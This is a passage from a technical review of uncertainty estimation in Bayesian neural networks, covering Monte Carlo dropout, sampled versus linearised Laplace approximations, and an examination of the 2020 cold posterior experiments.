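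Applied studies are more favourable, though they test less than this. *Which Model to Trust* (2021), a comparison of models for control tasks, states that Concrete Dropout matches hand-tuned dropout on several tasks. *Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks for Geophysical Applications* (2021) reports that the learned dropout rates converge to the same values from any starting rate. This stability is convenient, but the rates can still give the wrong spread.

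The ELBO can also favour a dropout rate that makes predictions worse. In his thesis, Gal trained networks with four hidden layers of 1,024 units at a range of rates. With an assumed noise precision of 50, the ELBO and the test log-likelihood rose and fell together. The network began to underfit at a rate of 0.75 and failed to converge at 0.9. With a precision of 10, a rate of 0.5 had a higher ELBO than no dropout but a worse test log-likelihood. One explanation he offers is that the entropy term dominates when the network is large relative to the dataset. The mismatch disappeared when he repeated the experiment with 1,000 times more data, which supports this explanation.

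### Effects on fit in larger networks

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Dropout Reduces Underfitting*, measured how dropout affects the fit of image classifiers trained on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. For a large Vision Transformer, ViT-B, raising the dropout rate steadily lowered training accuracy, while test accuracy peaked at a rate of 0.15. For small enough networks or large enough datasets, the best rate was zero. These results agree in direction with Gal's theory, in which the best rate rises with network size and falls with the amount of data.

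The smallest version, ViT-T, did much worse with dropout:

| ViT-T | Test accuracy | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 73.9% | 3.443 |
| Dropout at 0.1 throughout | 67.9% | 3.885 |
| Dropout early in training only | 74.3% | 3.394 |

Removing dropout improved both the training loss and the test accuracy, which is a sign of underfitting. In larger networks, stochastic depth, a variant of dropout that skips whole blocks of layers, instead prevented overfitting. Training ViT-B without it lowered the training loss from 2.817 to 2.255 but also lowered the test accuracy from 81.6% to 77.0%.

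Early dropout did slightly better than no dropout on all the small networks that Liu and colleagues tested, but it did not help ViT-B. Each training step uses only a small batch of images, and they attribute the improvement to dropout making the direction of the step more consistent from batch to batch. For roughly the first 1,000 steps, dropout also brought that direction closer to the one the whole dataset would give. The benefit of early dropout shrank with very large batches, as expected from this explanation.

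Early dropout improves the fit by switching off the noise after the early part of training. It does not fix Monte Carlo dropout, however, because that noise is the source of the uncertainty estimate. Turning dropout back on for predictions would expose the network to noise it had stopped training with. Liu and colleagues studied ordinary predictions and did not try this.

Leaving dropout on at prediction time does not always reduce accuracy. Mitros and Mac Namee (2019), in *On the Validity of Bayesian Neural Networks for Uncertainty Estimation*, compared three image networks with and without Monte Carlo dropout on three datasets. Dropout lowered accuracy in five of the nine comparisons and raised it in four, by at most 1.5 points either way. Calibration error fell in seven of the nine. VGG16, an older design, lost a little accuracy on every dataset, but its calibration error fell by 37% to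 53%. Their tables have no error bars, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Gains from dropout also need to be measured against the same network without dropout. On the Boston housing data, Gal and Ghahramani reported an average test log-likelihood of −2.46 with dropout, compared with −2.90 for an earlier variational method. Their network scored −2.59 without dropout, so about 70% of the improvement came from something else. They used dropout rates of only 0.05 or 0.005, far below the 0.5 common in image networks at the time.

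### Gaps between the data

Even a well-chosen rate can't give the right uncertainty everywhere. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and dropout on the hidden units. At a given input, the hidden activations are fixed and only the switches on the output weights are random. Because the switches are independent, the predictive variance is a simple sum:

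$$\text{Var}\,f(x) = \sum_i \text{Var}(w_i)\,\text{ReLU}(a_i(x))^2 + \text{Var}(b)$$

Here $w_i$ is the output weight of unit $i$, $b$ is a constant added to the output, and $a_i(x)$ is a linear function of the input. Each squared ReLU is convex because it is zero on one side and a rising parabola on the other. A sum of convex functions is also convex, and between any two points a convex function never exceeds the larger of its values at those points.

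So if the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.1 at two clusters of data, they can't have a larger one anywhere on the line between them. Changing the dropout rate, prior or optimiser doesn't remove this limit. The exact posterior doesn't have it. On a dataset with two clusters, Foong and colleagues ran a sampling method for a long time and also computed the Gaussian process that describes an infinitely wide network. The two results agreed closely, and both gave much higher uncertainty between the clusters than at them. Dropout gave about the same uncertainty in both places.

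The theorem doesn't apply to networks with two or more hidden layers. Foong and colleagues proved that, at any dropout rate between 0 and 1, a large enough network with two hidden layers can match any continuous average prediction and any continuous variance as closely as desired. This result doesn't hold if dropout also removes inputs, because the variance then can't be small at two points whose average predictions are very different.

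Training doesn't necessarily find these solutions. When Foong and colleagues added layers to networks with 50 units per layer, dropout's standard deviation was still often about ten times too small between the clusters of data, making it overconfident there, and somewhat too large at the clusters, making it underconfident.

They then tested whether this matters for choosing which data to label. They started each method with five labeled examples from a 14-dimensional dataset on ship engines, then labeled the example with the highest estimated uncertainty and added it to the training data, repeating this step 50 times. The table compares the resulting test errors with the error from choosing examples at random. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.

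| Hidden layers | Gaussian process: chosen | Gaussian process: random | Dropout: chosen | Dropout: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Foong and colleagues used dropout's uncertainty to choose which points to sample. With one hidden layer, this was three times worse than choosing at random. The uncertainty stayed high in clusters that had already been sampled heavily, so the method kept sampling them and missed others. Osband and colleagues had predicted this failure. It was less severe in deeper networks, but their uncertainty was still of little use.

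In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (December 2025), Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik found the same problem in simpler data. They fitted three models to 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a wavy curve, with a gap in the middle of the training inputs. The models were a Gaussian process, a Bayesian neural network fitted by sampling, and a dropout network with two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15. The Gaussian process and the Bayesian network became less certain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The spread of the dropout network's predictions was nearly constant across the range, even though the convexity theorem does not apply to networks with two hidden layers.

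In a two-dimensional version, the dropout network needed 10,000 training points to fit about as well as the Gaussian process did with 500. The network's spread was again constant, even in a gap in the data where its errors were large.

The comparison is limited because the dropout network used ReLU units while the Bayesian network used tanh. The settings also stayed the same for every dataset size, so the comparison doesn't test what happens when the dropout rate is retuned as data grow. Djupskås and colleagues call for more experiments before anyone rejects the method outright.

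They also found that dropout networks trained from different random starting points disagreed most where data were scarce, so pooling their predictions gave intervals that did widen in the gap. Pooling networks trained without dropout gave intervals even more like the Bayesian ones. Such a pool of networks is an ensemble, the usual point of comparison for Bayesian methods, and it requires training several networks, which Monte Carlo dropout was meant to avoid.

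## The Laplace approximation: sampled weights underfit, linearised predictions do not

The Laplace approximation also needs only one trained network, but unlike dropout at a fixed rate, it bases its uncertainty on how much the data constrain each direction in weight space. The modeller trains the network with weight decay and then places a Gaussian around the MAP estimate, $\hat\theta$. This doesn't change the trained weights, so if the Bayesian prediction fits worse than the trained network, averaging over the Gaussian must be the cause.

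### One Gaussian, two ways to predict

For regression with noise variance $s^2$ and prior precision $\alpha$, the usual covariance $\Sigma$ satisfies

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{s^2}\sum_{i=1}^n g_i g_i^\top + \alpha I$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the network's output on training example $i$ with respect to the weights. If moving the weights in some direction changes the training outputs a lot, the sum is large and the Gaussian is narrow in that direction. If no training output changes, the sum is zero and the variance is $1/\alpha$, the same as the prior's. The formula is the one for linear regression with gradients in place of inputs.

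The exact curvature of the loss also has a term containing the network's second derivatives. Most implementations drop this term because it takes a lot of computation and can produce negative variances. The remaining sum is the Gauss–Newton approximation.

A software library, *laplax* (2025), describes two ways to turn this Gaussian into predictions. Sampled Laplace draws weights from it, runs the network with each draw and averages the outputs. Linearised Laplace replaces the network with its first-order expansion in the weights:

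$$f_{\text{lin}}(x, \theta) = f(x, \hat\theta) + g(x)^\top(\theta - \hat\theta)$$

The linearised model is still nonlinear in the input $x$. In regression, it gives a Gaussian prediction with mean $f(x, \hat\theta)$ and variance $g(x)^\top \Sigma\, g(x) + s^2$, so it needs no sampling.

### Two weights in a curved valley

Suppose a network has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and outputs $f = ab$, and there are many observations of the target 1. Every setting with $ab = 1$ fits perfectly. Among these, weight decay selects $a = b = 1$ or $a = b = -1$. Suppose training finds the positive solution and the prior precision is 0.25.

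Raising both weights together changes the output, so the data make the Gaussian very narrow in that direction. Raising $a$ and lowering $b$ by the same amount leaves the output unchanged to first order, so the variance in that direction is $1/0.25 = 4$. A sample therefore has $a = 1 + t$ and $b = 1 - t$, where $t$ has variance 2, and its prediction is

$$ab = (1+t)(1-t) = 1 - t^2$$

The average prediction is $1 - 2 = -1$. No sample predicts more than 1, so the errors cannot cancel.

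The good solutions form a curved valley, $b = 1/a$, while the Gaussian spreads along a straight line that touches the valley only at $a = b = 1$. One standard deviation along this line, the weights are $a = 2.41$ and $b = -0.41$, and the network predicts −1. At that value of $a$, the valley is at $b = 0.41$. The exact posterior follows the curve, and its average prediction is 1.

The linearised network predicts $a + b - 1$, which equals 1 everywhere on the straight line. Its average therefore stays at 1.

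Using the exact curvature instead of the Gauss–Newton approximation doesn't solve the problem. It reduces the variance along the line from 4 to 2, which raises the average sampled prediction only to 0.

### Evidence from regression and image classification

*'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared sampled and linearised Laplace predictions on nine regression datasets. It credits Neil Lawrence's 2001 thesis with showing that the sampled version severely underfits. The table gives the paper's average test log-likelihoods (higher is better) for networks with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units.

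| Dataset | MAP | Sampled | Linearised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | −1.12 | −2.77 | −0.82 |
| Naval | 5.48 | 3.19 | 6.40 |
| Power | −2.85 | −3.41 | −2.83 |
| Yacht | −2.51 | −3.75 | −1.01 |

Linearised predictions scored higher than sampled ones on all nine datasets, although on three of them the gap was at most 0.08. The gains over MAP are harder to interpret, because the search for the best settings allowed the Laplace networks to train for longer.

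Foong and colleagues also tested predictions on unfamiliar inputs. They sorted each dataset by one input, removed the middle third, and predicted it from the rest. On the energy data, the MAP network scored −104.5, sampled Laplace −14.1 and linearised Laplace −6.5. On the naval data, the scores were −260.3, 2.2 and −15.7, so sampled Laplace did best in the gap even though it did much worse on familiar inputs.

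Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020) extended the comparison to image classifiers in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*. They used a covariance with correlations only within each layer.

| | MAP | Sampled | Linearised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST accuracy | 91.4% | 84.4% | 92.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST NLL | 0.258 | 0.942 | 0.244 |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | 80.9% | 21.7% | 81.4% |
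| CIFAR-10 NLL | 0.605 | 2.114 | 0.601 |

Predicting equal probability for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes gives an NLL of 2.303, so sampling weights from the Gaussian destroyed most of what the network had learned.

Immer and colleagues argue that the usual procedure approximates the posterior of one model and predicts with another. Dropping the network's second derivatives is exact if the network is linear in its weights, so the Gaussian approximates the linearised model's posterior, and predictions should use that model too. They illustrate the mismatch with a small classifier trained on labels that change from 0 to 1 as the input rises. The exact posterior contains only positive slopes, but the symmetric Gaussian extends to negative ones, which make the network predict the labels in reverse.

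This is a good reason to linearise, but it isn't a full explanation. In the two-weight example, sampling fails even with the exact curvature, because no Gaussian with that much variance can follow a curved valley.

### Reparameterisation

Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024) give a more general account of the valley in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*. They call a change of weights a reparameterisation if it leaves the network's function the same. For example, doubling the weight into a ReLU unit and halving the weight out of it changes no predictions. They also study changes that preserve only the training predictions.

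Their analysis separates the directions that change the training outputs from the flat ones, where all of the Gaussian's variance comes from the prior. Moving a linear model's weights any distance in a flat direction leaves its training predictions unchanged, but for a neural network this generally holds only to first order. Linearising the network removes the higher-order changes, which is why adding this second approximation improves the fit.

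(Roy and colleagues also say that the exact posterior should give every version of the same function the same density. This isn't true with a Gaussian prior. In the two-weight example, the density at $a = 2$, $b = 0.5$ is about 75% of its value at $a = b = 1$. The explanation needs only the weaker fact that the exact posterior stays in the valley.)

If flat directions cause the underfitting, having fewer of them should reduce it. Roy and colleagues tested this by adding training data while keeping the number of weights fixed. The extra data constrained more directions, and sampled Laplace underfit less. But extra data also narrow the Gaussian in directions that were already constrained, so the test doesn't show which effect reduced the underfitting.

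They then replaced the single Gaussian draw with a diffusion: many small random steps, with the curvature recalculated after each one. In the two-weight example, this allows the path to bend. At $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$, raising $a$ by 0.04 requires lowering $b$ by only 0.01 to stay in the valley. With the same prior precision for every method, the test accuracies were:

| | Sampled | Linearised | Diffusion |
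|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14.6% | 92.6% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.7% | 86.3% | 90.5% |

It is unclear whether following the valley produced these gains. Roy and colleagues describe the tested diffusion as moving only in directions that change the training predictions, which removes the flat directions. Miani's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, presents the same results but describes a diffusion that also includes the prior's variance in every direction. If the first description is right, the experiment shows that removing variance from the flat directions restores the fit, but not that following the valley does.

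The later paper *Tubular Low-Rank Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (David, 2025) tests the path's contribution more directly. It builds a path of low-loss weight settings from the MAP estimate and samples around points on it, adding noise only in directions of high curvature. On the 100-class benchmark CIFAR-100, calibration error fell from 0.096 for the MAP estimate to 0.013. Sampling around the MAP estimate alone gave most of this improvement, so the path contributed little.

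David also compared the method with temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's scores by one constant tuned on held-out data and involves no posterior. Temperature scaling had a calibration error of 0.028 on CIFAR-100, and on ImageNet it had a lower calibration error and NLL than David's method.

### Raising the prior precision after training

A common workaround is to train with one prior precision and build the Gaussian with a higher one, which narrows the Gaussian without shrinking the trained weights any further. The first precision controls the weight decay and the second controls the spread. With sampled predictions, the second precision also has to keep the samples close to the low-loss region, so it can't be chosen only to represent uncertainty.

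We can see the conflict by adding a third weight to the example, so that $f = ab + cx$, with $x = 0$ in every training observation. Like the second weight in the linear regression example, $c$ keeps its prior standard deviation of 2, and it should contribute that much uncertainty to the prediction at a new input $x = 1$.

| Precision used in the Gaussian | Average sampled prediction at $x = 0$ | Standard deviation from $c$ at $x = 1$ |
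|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.14 |

Raising the precision to 50 nearly restores the fit but makes the standard deviation at the new input 93% smaller than it should be. The linearised network gets both the fit and the standard deviation right at the original precision of 0.25.

Cooling the whole Gaussian has the same drawback, and $T = 0.005$ gives exactly the bottom row. Tempering only the likelihood leaves the average at −1, because the likelihood has no curvature in the flat direction for tempering to increase.

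Empirical Bayes doesn't resolve the conflict either. For the posterior in *Bayes without Underfitting*, it sets the prior precision to the number of directions the data constrain, divided by the squared length of the trained weights. (The published formula is the reciprocal of this, which is the variance.) In the example the precision is 1/2, and the average sampled prediction is still 0. As in linear regression, the flat directions provide no evidence about how wide their prior should be.

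Immer and colleagues tested a similar fix called dampening, introduced by Ritter and colleagues in 2018, which can shrink the Gaussian. On CIFAR-10, it raised sampled accuracy from 21.7% to 80.8%, and its NLL of 0.588 was slightly better than the linearised network's. They also measured uncertainty on unfamiliar images by comparing CIFAR-10 photographs with pictures of house numbers. A randomly chosen house number received higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen photograph 78% of the time with dampening, 79% with the MAP network and 84% with linearisation, so dampening had no advantage over ordinary training on this task. With Fashion-MNIST as the familiar data and handwritten digits as the unfamiliar data, dampening scored 95%, close to linearisation's 96% and well above MAP's 86%.

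Roy and colleagues had to use a high prior precision to get usable samples on CIFAR-10, which is why their sampled accuracy was much higher there than on MNIST. They warn that doing so shrinks predictive uncertainty "to almost zero".

The precision chosen after training matters less if the network was trained under a suitable prior. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026) shows this for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. When the prior was estimated before fine-tuning, the MAP model was already well calibrated, and different ways of choosing the precision after training gave similar NLLs. Training under the prior also makes empirical Bayes more reliable, because the Laplace formula for the probability of the data assumes that the trained weights are the MAP estimate under the prior being evaluated.

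### What linearisation costs

In regression, the average linearised prediction equals the MAP prediction for every input and every prior precision, so averaging cannot make the trained network more accurate. It also cannot improve accuracy in two-class problems, because a symmetric spread around the MAP score moves the probability towards 50% but never across it. With more classes, unequal spreads can change the predicted class, though not necessarily for the better. The small accuracy gains in Immer and colleagues' image results may also reflect weight decay, since they tuned the prior precision separately for each method.

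Linearised predictions can still be too wide. On a small digit-recognition dataset, Immer and colleagues reported an NLL of 0.094 for MAP, 0.250 for linearised Laplace and 0.875 for sampled Laplace. Treating the weights as independent raised the linearised NLL to 0.409, which is consistent with mean-field approximations producing excess variance in linear models. Cheng and colleagues also used a linearised network with independent weights and found that the effect of temperature varied.

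*Bayes without Underfitting* proves that linearised Laplace always leaves some variance at the training inputs. If the prior is wide and the network can fit every example separately, this variance is close to the assumed label-noise variance. This variance is correct for the linearised model, so it is a fault only if the assumed label noise is too high.

For data with little noise, the paper proposes keeping only the flat directions, which are those along which the weights can move without changing a linearised network's predictions on the training data. On CIFAR-10, this method and the MAP network both had an accuracy of 89.4% and an NLL of 0.422, so averaging did not help on images like those in the training set. Fadel and colleagues split the directions in a similar way in their variational method.

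A version that needs less computation preserves each training example's loss, to first order, instead of all its outputs. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 85.5% and its NLL rose to 2.643. The guarantee holds only near the trained weights, so large steps can still move the weights out of the low-loss region.

Linearisation needs a separate gradient for each output, so it takes a lot of computation when there are many classes. The gradients of ReLU networks also jump where a unit switches on or off. Foong and colleagues found matching jumps in the linearised uncertainty, so they used tanh units instead. Despite these problems, *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026) still uses linearisation to avoid the severe underfitting of sampled Laplace.

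## The 2020 cold posterior experiments

Dropout, mean-field inference and the Laplace approximation all replace the posterior with something simpler, so their failures don't show whether a deep network's exact posterior would predict well. In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues tried to find out by sampling from the posterior. On both of their tasks, the standard posterior at $T = 1$ predicted worse than ordinary training, and cooling it to $T < 1$ improved the predictions a lot. This was a problem for most research on Bayesian networks, which aimed to approximate the standard posterior more accurately.

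### Two networks and their baselines

For the image task, Wenzel and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. During training, they randomly flipped each image left to right and shifted it by up to four pixels, which is called data augmentation.

The text task was to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, using 20,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. The network was a CNN-LSTM, which has convolutional layers that detect short patterns of words and a recurrent layer that processes them in order. Every weight in both networks had a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance 1, and cooling applied to the whole posterior, including the prior.

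The baseline was a single network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way of minimising the loss in small steps. Its comparison with the Bayesian network isn't entirely even. On CIFAR-10, the baseline used its own weight decay coefficient of 0.002. If that number multiplies the sum of the squared weights, it corresponds to a prior variance of 0.005, far below the Bayesian network's 1. On IMDB, the baseline used the same prior as the Bayesian network, but it overfitted after about ten passes through the data. Wenzel and colleagues therefore reported its best test score from any pass, which inflates the baseline's result because the stopping point was chosen on the test set.

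### How the sampler works

The sampler gives each weight a momentum as well as a value. It uses the negative log posterior, up to a constant, as an energy:

$$U(\theta) = -\log p(D \mid \theta) - \log p(\theta)$$

Each step has three parts:

1. Estimate the gradient of $U$ from a small batch of training examples, scaled up to the size of the whole dataset.
2. Update the momentum: $m \leftarrow (1 - h\gamma)\,m - h\,\nabla U(\theta) + \sqrt{2\gamma h T}\,\varepsilon$
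3. Move the weights: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + h\,m$

Here $h$ is the step size, $\gamma$ is a friction constant and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with variance 1, drawn anew at each step. This procedure approximates Langevin dynamics, a physical model of a particle pushed around by random collisions.

The temperature affects only the size of the noise. With the CIFAR-10 settings at full step size, friction removes 2% of the momentum at each step, and the added noise has a standard deviation of $0.2\sqrt{T}$, which is 0.2 at $T = 1$ and 0.02 at $T = 0.01$. At $T = 0$ there is no noise, and with a constant step size the procedure is exactly SGD with momentum.

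The case of a single weight with energy $U = k\theta^2/2$ shows why this samples the right distribution. The gradient pulls the weight towards zero, the noise pushes it away, and its variance settles at $T/k$. The cold posterior, which is proportional to $e^{-U/T}$, has the same variance.

The match is exact only for infinitely small steps and exact gradients. Wenzel and colleagues used two techniques to reduce the error. One, called preconditioning, rescales each layer so that all layers move at suitable speeds. The other varies the step size in cycles: it starts large, so that the weights travel far, and then falls to nearly zero, so that the simulation becomes accurate before the sampler saves a network. On CIFAR-10, the sampler made 1,500 passes through the data. It discarded the first 150 and saved one network every 50 passes after that, which gave 27 networks to average. (For IMDB,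 the paper reports seven networks, although its stated schedule would give 18.)

### Accuracy at different temperatures

On CIFAR-10, accuracy and NLL improved clearly at temperatures below about 0.1, and the gain lasted down to 0.0001. At 0.0001, the averaged predictions still beat the SGD baseline's accuracy of 92.2%, while at $T = 1$ they reached only 88.2%. On IMDB, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Lowering the temperature also reduced the calibration error on both tasks.

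The win over SGD is less surprising than the win over $T = 1$, because SGD produces a single network while the cold result averages 27, and averaging several ordinary networks usually helps too. Sampling at $T = 0.0001$ adds very little noise, so the saved networks are probably close to what SGD would find if it restarted with large steps each cycle.

Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, reran both experiments with the published code. The table shows their results beside the original ones.

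| | Accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $T = 1$, original | 88.2% | 0.358 |
| CIFAR-10, $T = 1$, rerun | 87.5% | 0.376 |
| CIFAR-10, $T = 0.1$, rerun | 91.1% | 0.282 |
| IMDB, $T = 1$, original | 82.0% | 0.425 |
| IMDB, $T = 1$, rerun | 85.5% | 0.35 |

The rerun confirmed the cold posterior effect on CIFAR-10, though Izmailov and colleagues attribute it to data augmentation. On IMDB, the same code with its default settings gave a much better result at $T = 1$ than the original paper reports. This matters because Wenzel and colleagues rely on IMDB to rule out one of the main explanations for the effect.

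### Checking the simulation

If the sampler doesn't reach the true posterior, bad predictions at $T = 1$ aren't evidence for or against Bayesian inference. Wenzel and colleagues therefore looked for quantities whose correct values are known even when the posterior isn't.

One is the kinetic temperature, the average squared momentum after allowing for the rescaling of the layers. In an accurate simulation it averages $T$, and its exact distribution is known, so 99% of measurements should fall within a calculable range. The other is the configurational temperature:

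$$\hat T_C = \frac{\theta \cdot \nabla U(\theta)}{d}$$

where $d$ is the number of weights. It should also average $T$. In the one-weight example, $\theta \cdot \nabla U$ is $k\theta^2$, and since $\theta^2$ averages $T/k$, the result is $T$.

They ran the sampler at $T = 1$ with and without the two techniques for reducing error.

| | Kinetic measurements in range | Configurational temperature | Accuracy |
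|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 99% | 1 | |
| CIFAR-10, both techniques | 98.9% | 0.94 | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-10, neither | 67.6% | 1.7 | 86.9% |
| IMDB, both techniques | 95.4% | 0.991 | 82.0% |
| IMDB, cyclical steps only | 76.1% | 1.012 | 51.3% |
| IMDB, neither | 38.4% | 1.014 | 50.0% |

Wenzel and colleagues conclude with "reasonably high confidence" that poor simulation isn't the cause. I think the table supports a weaker conclusion. The configurational temperature on CIFAR-10 is 0.94 with a standard error of 0.011, which is measurably wrong. On IMDB, 4.6% of the kinetic measurements fall outside the range instead of the expected 1%.

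The configurational temperature also failed to detect that the IMDB network did no better than guessing without the two techniques. It was still within 2% of the correct value, probably because this network has far more weights than training reviews. A weight that follows its prior contributes 1 on average, so many such weights can hide serious errors in the few that the data constrain.

The kinetic temperature did detect the breakdown, but it measures only the momentum. At full step size, the momentum stops depending on its starting value within a few hundred steps, which is about one pass through CIFAR-10. The weights could take far longer to explore the posterior.

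Yao made a similar criticism soon after the paper appeared, in a blog post called *How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?* (2020). He wrote that a more obvious test would be to start several runs from different points and check whether they end up sampling the same distribution. Two of the original researchers later worked on *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (Noci, Roth and colleagues, 2021), which is also more cautious. The team monitored the same diagnostics closely and still could not exclude inaccurate sampling.

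### The missing correction step

Many samplers check each proposed move and sometimes reject it, which removes the bias that finite steps cause. This check needs the energy over the full dataset, which takes too much computation for a large network, so Wenzel and colleagues left it out. To see whether this mattered, they compared their sampler with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower method that includes the check, on a problem small enough for both.

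They drew the weights of a small network from its prior and used the network to label 100 training examples, each with five inputs and one of three labels. They then sampled the posteriors of networks with one to three layers of ten units. Because the data came from the model, $T = 1$ should be the best temperature, and it was for both samplers. The two samplers' predictions were close to each other, with a KL divergence of about 0.00001 for one layer and 0.001 for two or three.

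This is good evidence that the code samples correctly when the problem is easy. It is weaker evidence for ResNet-20, whose posterior is much harder to explore. Yao saw an obvious gap between the two samplers in the deeper of these small networks, where Wenzel and colleagues saw close agreement. In theory, $T = 1$ is guaranteed to be best only when results are averaged over many networks drawn from the prior, and this test used one.

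### Noise from small batches

Estimating the gradient from a small batch adds noise, which has the same effect as raising the temperature. A run with a nominal temperature of 1 might therefore sample a warmer posterior, and lowering the nominal temperature would correct this.

Wenzel and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with batches of 32, 64, 128 and 256 images. Temperatures below 1 were best for every batch size. The smallest batches gave the lowest NLL on both tasks, although they have the most noise. So small-batch noise alone doesn't explain the effect on CIFAR-10.

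The IMDB results are less clear. Izmailov and colleagues point out that the original paper's plot shows good performance at $T = 1$ with large batches. They add that this kind of sampler's predictions depend heavily on the batch size and learning rate, and that its errors should tend to make the sampled distribution too wide.

### Too few networks in the average

Wilson and Izmailov's argument about too few samples could apply here. At $T = 1$, the predictions might be poor just because an average over only 27 networks is noisy. If so, adding more networks would fix them.

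For an average of $S$ networks, theory gives the expected test loss as

$$C(S) = C(\infty) + \frac{a_1}{S} + \frac{a_2}{S^2} + \dots$$

where $C(\infty)$ is the loss of an infinitely large average. Wenzel and colleagues estimated it by fitting this curve to averages of at least 20 networks. On CIFAR-10 at $T = 1$, they got 0.341, compared with the 0.358 they had measured. More sampling would therefore help a little, but not nearly enough to match the colder posteriors. The estimate does assume that a longer run would keep producing networks of the same kind. If the sampler never reaches some region of good networks, the curve can't account for them.

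### Losing a good starting point

SGD starts from carefully scaled random weights, which help it find solutions that do well on new data. The sampler's noise might destroy this advantage. To test this, Wenzel and colleagues trained ResNet-20 with SGD until it converged, ran the sampler for 500 passes through the data, then switched back to SGD. The network recovered its original accuracy and NLL.

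SGD could therefore recover from wherever the sampler had moved the weights. The experiment doesn't settle whether the sampled networks themselves still benefited from the good start.

### An improper likelihood

Wenzel and colleagues doubted that the likelihood caused the cold posterior effect, because the same likelihood works well with SGD. This argument is weak because the likelihood also affects the width of the posterior, which SGD doesn't use.

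They took more seriously the problem that data augmentation, dropout and batch normalisation (which rescales a network's internal signals using averages over each batch) change the training loss so that it is no longer the log of a proper likelihood.

Suppose a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for a photograph and 0.4 for its mirror image. A model that treats the flip as random would use the average probability, 0.65. Training on randomly flipped images averages the logarithms instead, which is equivalent to using 0.6. This value is never higher than the average because of Jensen's inequality, so Wenzel and colleagues named the corresponding distribution over weights a Jensen posterior. On their account, the usual formula still counts each original photograph as one example, however many versions of it the network sees.

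To test whether data augmentation and batch normalisation cause the cold posterior effect, Wenzel et al. trained ResNet-20 without augmentation and replaced batch normalisation with a method that normalises each image separately.

| ResNet-20 with a proper likelihood | Accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| $T = 1$ | 87.1% ± 0.13 | 0.392 ± 0.002 |
| $T = 0.0193$ | 87.8% ± 0.16 | 0.393 ± 0.015 |

Cooling still raised accuracy by 0.7 points, but it no longer improved the NLL, the main measure in this literature. Wenzel and colleagues call the result "slightly inconclusive".

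They nevertheless rejected the explanation, because the IMDB network already had a proper likelihood and still benefited from cooling. The IMDB rerun is important because, if the poor result at $T = 1$ came partly from the sampler's settings, IMDB is a much weaker counterexample and the CIFAR-10 test points towards the improper likelihood.

### The prior

Wenzel and colleagues found the prior the most convincing explanation for the cold posterior effect. They drew random weights for ResNet-20 from the standard Gaussian prior and ran the resulting networks on the CIFAR-10 training images. A typical network put almost all the images in the same few classes. These classes differed from draw to draw, so averaging over 100 networks gave nearly equal probability to every class and hid the strong, unreasonable bias of each network.

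Scaling the prior to suit each layer didn't fix this. One prior used a common rule that gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its layer, and gave the biases (the constants added to each unit's signal) a variance of 1. A second prior used the same rule for the weights but held the biases almost exactly at zero. Both priors still produced networks that gave nearly the same answer for every image.

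This shows that the prior poorly describes anyone's beliefs about photographs. The prior may not cause the cold posterior effect, though, because data can correct such a preference, as Wilson and Izmailov found.

Three further experiments tested the prior's influence on the trained networks:

- **Prior variance.** For priors with scales from 0.001 to 10, the best temperature on CIFAR-10 was always well below 1. At 0.001, performance was poor at every temperature. The layer-scaled prior with variance 1 on the biases also left the effect in place and lowered performance overall.
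- **Network size.** On CIFAR-10, simple fully connected networks needed lower temperatures as they became deeper or wider.
- **Amount of data.** With fewer training images, the CIFAR-10 posterior at $T = 1$ got worse only gradually, while SGD's NLL rose sharply. With fewer reviews, the IMDB posterior got worse faster than SGD did.

The variance experiment rules out the simplest fix, choosing a better single width for the Gaussian prior. But batch normalisation limits what the experiment can show. In a layer followed by batch normalisation, multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the normalised output almost unchanged, so for much of ResNet-20 the prior's width has little effect on which functions are likely under the prior. One commenter on Yao's post objected that the tests also left out hierarchical priors, which learn a separate scale for each group of weights from the data. Researchers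 had used these priors in small networks since the 1990s.

A bad prior could explain why the cold posterior effect grows with network size, since each added weight adds another prior term but no new data. A sampler that works less well on larger networks could also explain it.

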